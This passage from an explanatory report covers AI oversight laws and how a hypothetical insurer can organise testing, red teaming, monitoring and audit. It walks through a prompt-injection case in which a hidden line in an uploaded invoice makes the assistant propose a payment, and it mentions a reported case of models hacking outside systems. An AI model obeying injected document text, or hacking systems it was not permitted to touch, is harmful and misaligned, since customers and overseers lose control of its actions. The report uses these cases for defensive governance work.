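| Routine testing | EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 17 | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| Routine testing | DORA, Article 24 | EU financial companies, except the smallest | January 17, 2025 |
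| Red teaming | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Red teaming | DORA, Article 26 | Financial companies chosen by their supervisors | January 17, 2025 |
| Monitoring | EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 72 | Deployers and providers of high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates as for high-risk testing |
| Risk assessment and incident reports | California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | January 1, 2026 |
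| Risk assessment and incident reports | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 1, 2027 |
| Audit | New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain automated hiring tools | Enforced since July 5, 2023 |

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring, law enforcement or pricing life and health insurance, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Under the Act, a system's "provider" is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The insurer would therefore be the provider of a pricing tool that it built on another company's model.

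The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. Delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected.

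Under the postponement, the Act's high-risk duties also apply to a system put into use before the relevant date, but only if the company significantly changes its design on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An insurer that launches a health insurance pricing tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting these duties if it makes no significant design changes. This gives companies a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make a system safer.

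The insurer's assistant explains policies and proposes small payments, so it is probably not high-risk. If the insurer serves customers in the EU, it still has to consider the Act's transparency rules. These have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People generally have to know that they are talking to a machine. The insurer can add an automatic test to check that a notice telling them so appears, and rerun it whenever the screen layout changes.

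### Routine testing

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which includes the 2026 amendments, Article 9 requires a provider to test a high-risk system before release, and at other times during development as appropriate. The provider must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, but the Act does not set the thresholds. An insurer that chose a pass mark only after testing its pricing tool would break the requirement to define thresholds beforehand.

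It does not set the frequency of later tests either. Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system that covers tests before, during and after development, "and the frequency with which they have to be carried out". The system must also include procedures for managing changes. A provider could write "every three months" or "every two years", as long as it can defend the choice as adequate for the risk.

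If EU financial law already governs a financial company's internal procedures, following those rules counts as meeting most of Article 17 of the AI Act. The company must still meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, is meant to turn Article 17 into requirements that an auditor can check. According to VDE, a German technology association, the draft covers verification, validation and control of changes, including planned changes to systems that keep learning in use.

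Article 25 of the Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This would give the insurer a legal basis for asking about model changes that affect its pricing tool. If the customer assistant is not high-risk, the requirement would not cover it, and the insurer would have to negotiate those terms itself.

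The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a separate law on the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial companies. It requires them to test, at least once a year, all systems that support critical or important functions. If the assistant becomes essential to handling claims, an insurer in the EU would have to include it in these tests. The law aims to keep services secure and running, so a company could comply without checking whether the assistant explains flood cover correctly.

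### Red teaming

For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It does not mention red teaming, but a fixed list of benign questions would be a poor way to evaluate those risks.

The Act is more explicit about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. This duty began on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

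Article 55 does not specify how often to test. A voluntary code, which companies can use to show that they comply, goes further. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, combine all three kinds of timing in its chapter on safety and security:

- Continuous: companies monitor a model after release and take account of serious incidents.
- By change: they run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they define in advance, for example by the amount of computing used in training, who has access to the model, or what tools it can use. They carry out a full assessment of systemic risk before release and repeat it when certain conditions arise.
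- By the calendar: every 12 months after release, they assess whether their safety framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They have to do this sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that it no longer works, such as a serious incident or a near miss.

The Code also does not require a company to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This saves work, but the company has to judge which parts those are, and it may judge wrongly after an unexpected change in a model's abilities.

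Few companies are likely to need the Code. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its lead drafters said they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warned that the Act's presumptive threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training might soon cover hundreds of models. Using such a model does not by itself make the insurer one of these providers. The insurer can ask its supplier whether the supplier follows the Code and when it last assessed the version on offer.

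California's Senate Bill 53, as signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require red teaming, so these developers decide how to assess the risks, but they must then follow their published framework.

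New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Developers should check the current text of both laws, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

DORA is a useful comparison because it sets separate intervals for ordinary tests and attacks by skilled testers. Ordinary tests take place every year. Financial companies selected by their supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, though a supervisor can ask for it more or less often. In these tests, specialists study the methods of real attackers and use them against the company's live systems. A company that uses its own testers must use outside testers for every third test.

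The longer interval makes sense for an exercise that is expensive and could disrupt live services. It would be too long for the insurer's assistant, whose supplier may replace the model several times in three years. The insurer can still set separate intervals but choose different lengths. Its own schedule has a full red-team exercise every year and smaller ones after major changes.

### Monitoring

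Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by September 2, 2027. Article 9 requires the provider to use the data to look for new risks, so the monitoring results have to reach the people responsible for testing.

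Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postpones the rules that define those systems. The amendment does not expressly postpone Article 72 itself, which is in a different chapter, but the most natural reading is that companies do not have to comply with it until the postponed rules apply.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs that they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, so a deployer that deleted every log after 30 days to protect privacy would usually break this rule. Financial companies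 meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law, and they keep the logs with the records that those laws require.

The American state laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that one occurred, so a company that monitors poorly can take months to notice a problem and still report it on time.

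### Audit and management review

New York City's Local Law 144 sets the clearest interval of any rule discussed here. An employer may not use a covered hiring tool if the tool's last bias audit is more than a year old. An annual deadline is easy to check in principle, although the state Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. But the deadline does not depend on whether the tool has changed, so an employer that installs a new version a month after an audit could rely on the old result for another eleven months.

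Under the EU's AI Act, timing depends more on changes to the system. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. According to a European Commission FAQ, a substantial modification may require a new assessment. For most of the high-risk purposes the Act lists, including insurance pricing, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it is not an independent audit.

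Some systems, such as certain biometric identification tools, need an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the provider's quality management system and then monitors it. The notified body also decides whether a proposed change to the quality system requires a new assessment, according to the text of the annex published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This makes the provider less tempted to describe every change as minor.

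Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers in California to disclose any use of outside evaluators but, unlike the White House accord, does not call on them to commission independent assessments.

Companies can also follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. NIST's comparison of its own framework with the final draft of the standard lists separate clauses for monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation (9.1), internal audit (9.2) and management review (9.3). The standard requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals that the company sets.

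Each clause covers a different job. At the insurer, monitoring might show that the assistant causes 18 confirmed serious failures a day. An internal auditor might then find that nobody reviewed a fifth of last month's alerts, so the true number is probably higher. At the management review, the directors have to decide what to do about both results, for example whether to hire more reviewers or stop the assistant from proposing payments. If the insurer held only the management review, they would decide without knowing that a fifth of the alerts had gone unread.

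## How should a company combine the four practices into one oversight function?

The insurer's product team, red team, conversation reviewers, complaints staff and auditors each learn things about the assistant that the others need. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer does little to prevent similar ones if the people who write the tests never hear about it. The company has to decide who runs each check, who acts on the results, and who may stop the assistant when the results are bad.

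### The three lines

Many companies, especially in finance, divide these duties according to the three lines model. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by Protecht, which sells risk management software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, made the model popular internationally in 2013. It dropped the word "defence" in 2020 and issued a new statement on July 8, 2026 (IIA, 2026).

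The first line runs the system and is responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and makes no management decisions. At the insurer, the product team and the claims managers form the first line, a separate AI risk team forms the second, and the internal audit department is the third.

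| Practice | Product team and claims managers | AI risk team | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine testing | Run tests while building and after every edit | Sets the pass mark, keeps the final questions secret and runs the release test | Checks that the reported score is the only one, or that the report mentions the others |
| Red teaming | Try obvious attacks early and repair what the red team finds | Leads the exercise, rates severity and retests repairs | Checks that findings reached the register and that someone tested the repairs |
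| Monitoring | Respond to alerts and switch off functions | Sets thresholds, plants known failures and samples dismissed alerts | Checks that alerts work and that someone reads them |
| Audit | Provide records | Provides records | Does the audit, or works with an outside firm if customers or regulators will rely on it |

In the IIA's 2020 text, the three lines are roles, not departments, and all three operate at the same time. Second-line staff are never fully independent under this model, because their work is part of management. The insurer's board can therefore use the AI risk team's report but shouldn't treat it as an audit. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the same core structure in the new statement.

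Some jobs fit the model badly. GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* criticizes the 2026 update for leaving unclear where information security and quality assurance belong, since both do operational work and also give advice. A red team can have the same problem. If the insurer's testers find the invoice attack and then write the fix, they have done first-line work, and someone else should retest the fix. Protecht suggests a division that helps with such cases, where the first line makes decisions, the second improves them, and the third checks how the company makes them.

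### Separating builders from checkers

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls it a best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Its Appendix A adds that, ideally, the people who verify and validate should also be different from those who test and evaluate. At the insurer, one person would write the assistant's instructions, another would run the 1,000 questions, and a third would check whether those questions represent what customers need. Many companies do not have three people suited to these roles.

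Separation helps because people tend to overlook the same things when they test a system as when they build it. Suppose the product team overlooks one in five of the ways the assistant could go wrong. If a tester also overlooks one in five, but independently, both would miss only one in 25. If the tester learned about the assistant from the product team and shares its assumptions, the second check may add almost nothing.

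Banks have worked with this separation for years. In the United States, their regulators' best-known advice on it was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which NIST's playbook still lists although the regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A junior tester at the insurer may have the expertise and independence but still be unable to delay a launch.

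In the guidance, validation means evaluating whether a model performs as expected and what its limitations are. It includes examining the design, comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring, so the term is broader than in NIST's usage. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. Internal audit judges whether the validation was rigorous but does not repeat it.

The guidance does not require any particular structure. It says the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review", not on how a bank organises its risk management. A knowledgeable colleague who asks hard questions and gets answers would therefore be better than a separate department that approves everything.

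The guidance does not bind the insurer, because it is for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. It also sets no enforceable standards. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover an assistant like the insurer's even at a bank. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the regulators, says they plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no new rules. The insurer can still use the three requirements for effective challenge, which apply as well to a chatbot as to a credit model.

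### The White House accord

Several developers of the most capable models have promised to set up a similar structure. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

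- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that repairs happen

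The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3, after meeting the companies. (Its statement names SpaceX in place of xAI.) By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

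The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch way of formalising self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Desai's objection that the accord doesn't define an auditor's independence also applies to the December deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

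The order of the deadlines may also cause difficulty. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed criteria to audit against. A company could use that month to settle the criteria with its auditor, but it could also leave them vague.

Mascellino says the layers monitor, check and report, but does not say that any of them can stop a release. That power may matter more than another check. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, people inside the company saw a danger but could not make the executives act. Letting such people report directly to a board committee could help, provided the committee is willing to overrule the executives.

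### Who may stop a release

NIST's playbook calls for a decision on whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. The insurer's head of product should not have the final say on this. Suppose a week's delay costs the company $50,000 and releasing a version with a serious fault costs $2 million. If a week is long enough to find and repair the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above 2.5 percent. But a head of product whose bonus depends on the launch date loses money by waiting and may lose nothing if a customer suffers later, so they will be tempted to demand much stronger evidence of a fault before agreeing to a delay.

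The insurer could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who may make it | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a function in use | The duty manager, alone and at once | The head of AI risk, once the function meets the criteria for restarting |
| Release a new version that meets every threshold | The head of product | The head of AI risk |
| Block a release | The head of AI risk | The chief executive, or only the board's risk committee if a serious failure is possible |
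| Accept a known weakness | The head of claims, up to an agreed loss | The head of AI risk |

Anyone who overrules a block should record the reasons, any extra controls and the date the permission ends. The board's risk committee should see each record at its next meeting. Otherwise, a company can overrule its testers without anyone having to take responsibility. The head of AI risk also needs direct access to the committee, because the chief executive probably decides her pay. The IIA considers such reporting lines consistent with the three lines model, and some regulators require them.

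Internal auditors can check whether people followed the rules for a release, but they should not vote on it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) protects their independence by keeping them out of management decisions. An auditor who approved a release could not credibly judge later whether the company had been right to release it.

If the AI risk team has a veto, the product team may search less carefully for faults because it expects someone else to catch them. The insurer can reduce this risk by letting the head of AI risk block a release but not approve one. The head of product still has to sign that the new version is ready, and remains responsible if it is not.

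Blocking a release is also not always safe, because the old version stays in use. If the new version repairs a security weakness, delaying it to investigate a minor fault may leave customers worse off. The bank guidance allows a bank to use a model before completing validation in urgent cases. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The insurer could likewise release the new version with payments switched off.

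### A shared register

The red team, reviewers, complaints staff and auditors should enter their findings in one register. Each entry needs the evidence, severity, owner, version affected, deadline and retest result. The owner should not be able to lower the severity or close the entry, since that would let the person responsible for a fault decide that it no longer matters.

NIST's playbook lists four responses to a risk. For the invoice attack, the insurer could mitigate the risk by requiring an employee to approve every payment based on an uploaded document, transfer it by buying cover against fraud, avoid it by removing payments from the assistant, or accept it by leaving the weakness in place and recording who agreed to that.

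Few organisations coordinate their checks well. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the information and software company Wolters Kluwer. Sixty percent said their organisations had not started to integrate this work or were at an early stage, and 9 percent said they had a mature system. The survey covered risk management in general, so the figures for AI may differ.

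### From a red-team discovery to an audit

The table follows the invoice attack through the register.

| Date | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | An invoice with a hidden line makes the assistant propose a $480 payment in 2 of 50 tries | Red team |
| March 3 | The discovery becomes finding 212, with a rating of "serious" because payments of this size need no approval; the head of AI risk blocks the launch | Red team and AI risk team |
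| March 4 | The payments manager becomes the owner, with a deadline of March 18 | Head of product |
| March 10 | A new instruction tells the assistant to ignore commands in uploaded documents | Product team |
| March 12 | The attack fails 50 times in a row; the head of AI risk closes the finding and lifts the block | Red team and AI risk team |
| March 13 | The invoice and four variants become regression tests | Test team |
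| April 6 | The assistant goes live, with an alert for uploaded files that contain hidden text | Reviewers |
| May 19 | The alert flags a real customer's invoice; the assistant has ignored the hidden text, and the fraud investigator opens a case | Reviewers |
| January 14 | An auditor reads the file and reports that 50 clean runs were too few | Internal audit |
| January 18 | The attack fails another 300 times; the retest procedure now states how many runs it requires | Red team and AI risk team |

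Because the attack rarely worked, the test team has to run the regression test 74 times after each update, as in a proper retest. If the fault returned at its old rate, a single run would miss it 96 percent of the time. The team can automate the runs because a program can check the log for a payment proposal.

In March, the red team could not have known whether real customers would try this attack. The alert on May 19 showed that at least one did, so the insurer can now give similar findings a higher priority. The alert also works even if the repair fails, because ordinary software can detect hidden text without relying on the model.

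The auditor might easily have missed this file. If the insurer closed 2,000 findings during the year and the auditor drew 60 at random, finding 212 had only a 3 percent chance of being selected. The auditor should therefore read all the serious findings, or a separate sample of them, and draw a random sample from the rest.

### From a complaint to a new test

Information also has to travel from customers back to the testers. On June 3, a customer complains that the assistant told her, in Spanish, that her deductible (the part of a loss that she pays herself) was $500, but the insurer subtracted $1,000 when it paid her claim. The complaints staff use the conversation's reference number to find the log and enter the case in the register as an incident.

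A reviewer finds the cause the next day. The document search works badly in Spanish and returned a general brochure instead of the customer's policy. The duty manager passes all Spanish questions about deductibles to employees. A search of the logs finds 1,100 conversations in Spanish in which the assistant relied on the brochure. Reviewers read all of them by June 12 and find 130 customers who received a wrong figure. The insurer writes to each of these customers.

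On June 15, the product team changes the assistant so that it takes the deductible from the customer's own record. Claims staff then write 80 questions in Spanish, based on the real conversations. They run the questions on the old version first, and it gets 31 wrong. This step is easy to skip, but it shows that the questions can detect the fault. The repaired version gets all 80 right.

The 80 questions join the full test on June 17, and the assistant resumes answering these questions. Even with no errors in 80 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 3.7 percent, so reviewers read extra conversations in Spanish for a month. They also begin tracking how often answers in each language rely on the brochure. The complaint also changes the red team's plan, and in July the team looks for other questions that lead the search to the wrong document.

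### How to tell whether the function works

The register can also show the directors how well the company deals with its findings.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from discovery to a successful retest, by severity | Slow repairs | It leaves out findings that are still open |
| Share of incidents that no test had covered | Gaps in the tests | The number of incidents may be too small to show a trend |
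| Share of repaired faults that return | Weak repairs | It is zero if nobody reruns the regression tests |
| Share of planted failures that reviewers catch | Inattentive or overloaded reviewers | Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Share of serious incidents that customers reported first | Weak monitoring | Customers may not notice or report a failure |
| Number of releases that went ahead over an objection | Checkers without authority | It is also zero if staff are afraid to object |

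Time to repair is the easiest of these measures to misread. Suppose the red team reports ten serious findings, and the product team repairs eight in five days each but leaves two open for 120 days. The average time to repair looks excellent at five days because it excludes the two findings that are still open. The directors should see the age of the oldest open finding beside the average.

It helps to ask why testing did not prevent each incident. Suppose the insurer had 20 incidents in a quarter. No test covered the situation in 12 of them. In five, a test existed but missed the fault. In the other three, the test detected the fault and someone released the assistant anyway. The insurer needs new tests for the first 12 and better tests for the next five, but more testing would not have prevented the last three. For those, it has to look at who decided to release the assistant.

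The headline figure is that 12 of the 20 incidents, or 60 percent, had no test. With so few incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent, so a fall to 50 percent in the next quarter would be weak evidence of improvement. The directors will learn more from reading the 12 cases than from the percentage.

Targets can make these measures less reliable. If the payments manager's bonus depends on fixing serious findings within ten days, she has a reason to argue that findings are not serious. The insurer can limit this by having the AI risk team rate the severity of findings and internal audit re-rate a sample.

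### What red teamers say about their employers

Some of these rules respond to problems red teamers have described. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described exercises just before release. By then a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed deadline.

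Hiring outside firms did not guarantee independence. Two men who worked for such firms described pressure to go easy on the defenders. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. The other had helped his team break into an AI weather service, pause the sensors connected to it and produce fake disaster warnings. Leaders first thought the warnings might be useful for publicity, but when they understood how deep the weakness went, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

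Other participants described red teaming that had become a checklist. One expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. This is closer to routine testing, because the list fixes in advance what counts as a failure. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety.

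The testers' rank also mattered. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. They may have been skilled, but they lacked the standing that the bank regulators consider part of effective challenge. Most companies also offered no formal psychological support to staff who had to look at disturbing material.

The study shows that these problems occur, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of those recruited had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The accounts come largely from red teamers, so managers might explain the same events differently. The study also did not measure whether companies with better structures found more faults.

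Like Majumdar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers throughout development. Ren and colleagues also want to connect red teamers with research on users. The insurer could go further and have the AI risk team, not the product team, hire any outside testers and receive their report.

### One central team or several

Suppose the insurer has ten AI systems, including the customer assistant. It could put all its testers, red teamers and reviewers in one central team or give each product its own team.

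A central team can use the same severity ratings for every system and notice when two products share a fault. It can employ an AI security specialist even if no single product has enough work for one. The company can also protect it more easily from a manager who wants to launch. But the staff of ten products may have to wait for its attention, and its members may know little about work such as claims handling. Separate teams for each product can test an idea the same afternoon and understand how a wrong answer would affect a customer. But they report to the people whose work they criticise, and each may repeat mistakes that another team has already made.

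One participant in Ren and colleagues' study also said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults suggested by that training, and become less creative. But outsiders can miss problems because they know too little about the product. Psychologists advising on an AI therapy product supplied standard questionnaires, which many users found confusing or unsatisfying when they came from a machine.

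A tester's knowledge mainly affects whether she finds a fault, while her independence mainly affects whether she reports it and insists on a repair. Suppose a tester in the product team finds 80 percent of serious faults but presses for a repair in only half of those cases, while an outsider finds 50 percent and presses for a repair in 90 percent of those cases. The insider then presses for repairs to 40 percent of all serious faults, and the outsider to 45 percent. If the two work together, find 80 percent and report to the AI risk team, which presses for a repair in 90 percent of those cases, the figure rises to 72 percent.

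The figures are invented, but they suggest how to organise a red-team exercise. The outsiders can spend the first two days attacking the assistant without a briefing, so that they do not adopt the product team's assumptions. An engineer and a claims handler then explain how the assistant works and join the exercise. The outsiders write the report.

A small central team with testers in each product team is probably the best arrangement for a company the size of the insurer. The central team keeps the register, sets severity, runs the release tests and leads the red teaming. The product testers do the daily work and also report to the head of AI risk, who contributes to their performance reviews. No study cited here compares this arrangement with the alternatives, so the insurer should change it if its own measures get worse.

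Internal audit should remain outside the central team. The 2026 statement allows a chief audit executive to take on second-line duties if the company has safeguards, but Protecht argues that safeguards do not resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. If the same person ran the red team and the audit, nobody inside the company could credibly tell the board that the red team's work was poor. Auditors can still use the shared register and talk regularly to the other teams, since the IIA says independence does not mean complete isolation.

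### A version for a small firm

A firm with 12 employees cannot staff three separate lines. The IIA's model allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line roles, and internal audit is not compulsory for every organisation. Someone other than the person who sets up the AI system should still check it.

Suppose an insurance broker has an assistant that handles 40 conversations a day. The office manager runs it, and a senior broker who did not help set it up checks it. Either of them can switch it off, and only the firm's owner can overrule the senior broker. The register is a spreadsheet. The rest can be equally simple:

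- **Routine testing:** The senior broker writes 100 questions and reruns them after each known change and once a month.
- **Red teaming:** Two colleagues spend an afternoon trying to make the assistant break its rules before it goes live and whenever it gains a new function.
- **Monitoring:** Someone reads every conversation. At two minutes each, this takes 80 minutes a day.
- **Audit:** Once a year, the firm's accountant or a manager from another broker checks ten entries in the register and asks for a demonstration of the off switch.

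Such a small test cannot show that serious failures are rare. Even if none of the 100 answers contains one, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 percent, or about one serious failure a day. The broker can partly make up for this by reading every conversation, which the large insurer cannot afford to do. But whoever reads them may spot a failure only after the customer has acted on the answer, so the broker should not let the assistant make payments or change records without approval.

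### A version for a company that buys its model

The insurer buys its model, so it needs to know which work it can leave to the supplier. The Federal Reserve's guidance says that the principles of model risk management still apply when a bank buys a model and the seller withholds its code or data. Under the guidance, the bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should document and justify any changes it makes to suit its business. For the insurer, those changes would include its own instructions and document search.

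| Practice | What to get from the supplier | What the insurer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine testing | Results for the exact version on offer | Test the whole assistant on its own customers' questions |
| Red teaming | The number and severity of findings, and the weaknesses that remain | Attack its own tools, documents and approval steps |
| Monitoring | Notice of changes, and of incidents at other customers | Watch conversations, payments and complaints |
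| Audit | The auditor's report, with its scope and dates | Audit its own controls, including whether anyone reads the supplier's notices |

NIST's playbook advises companies to document the risks that remain in a system and disclose them to the organisations that acquire it. The insurer should enter each of these risks in its own register and name one of its employees as the owner. For example, the supplier might disclose that its model sometimes obeys text hidden in images. The insurer cannot order the supplier to fix this, so a finding assigned to the supplier could stay open for years. If the payments manager owns the finding, they can stop the assistant from accepting photographs of invoices until the supplier fixes the problem.

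A firm that buys a complete assistant has less control than one that buys only a model. It may be unable to see the assistant's instructions or choose the model version. Before signing, it should check that it can download the conversations, switch off individual functions and receive notice of changes. If the supplier will not provide the conversations, the firm has no practical way to monitor what the assistant tells customers. It should then use the product only to write drafts that an employee reads before sending.
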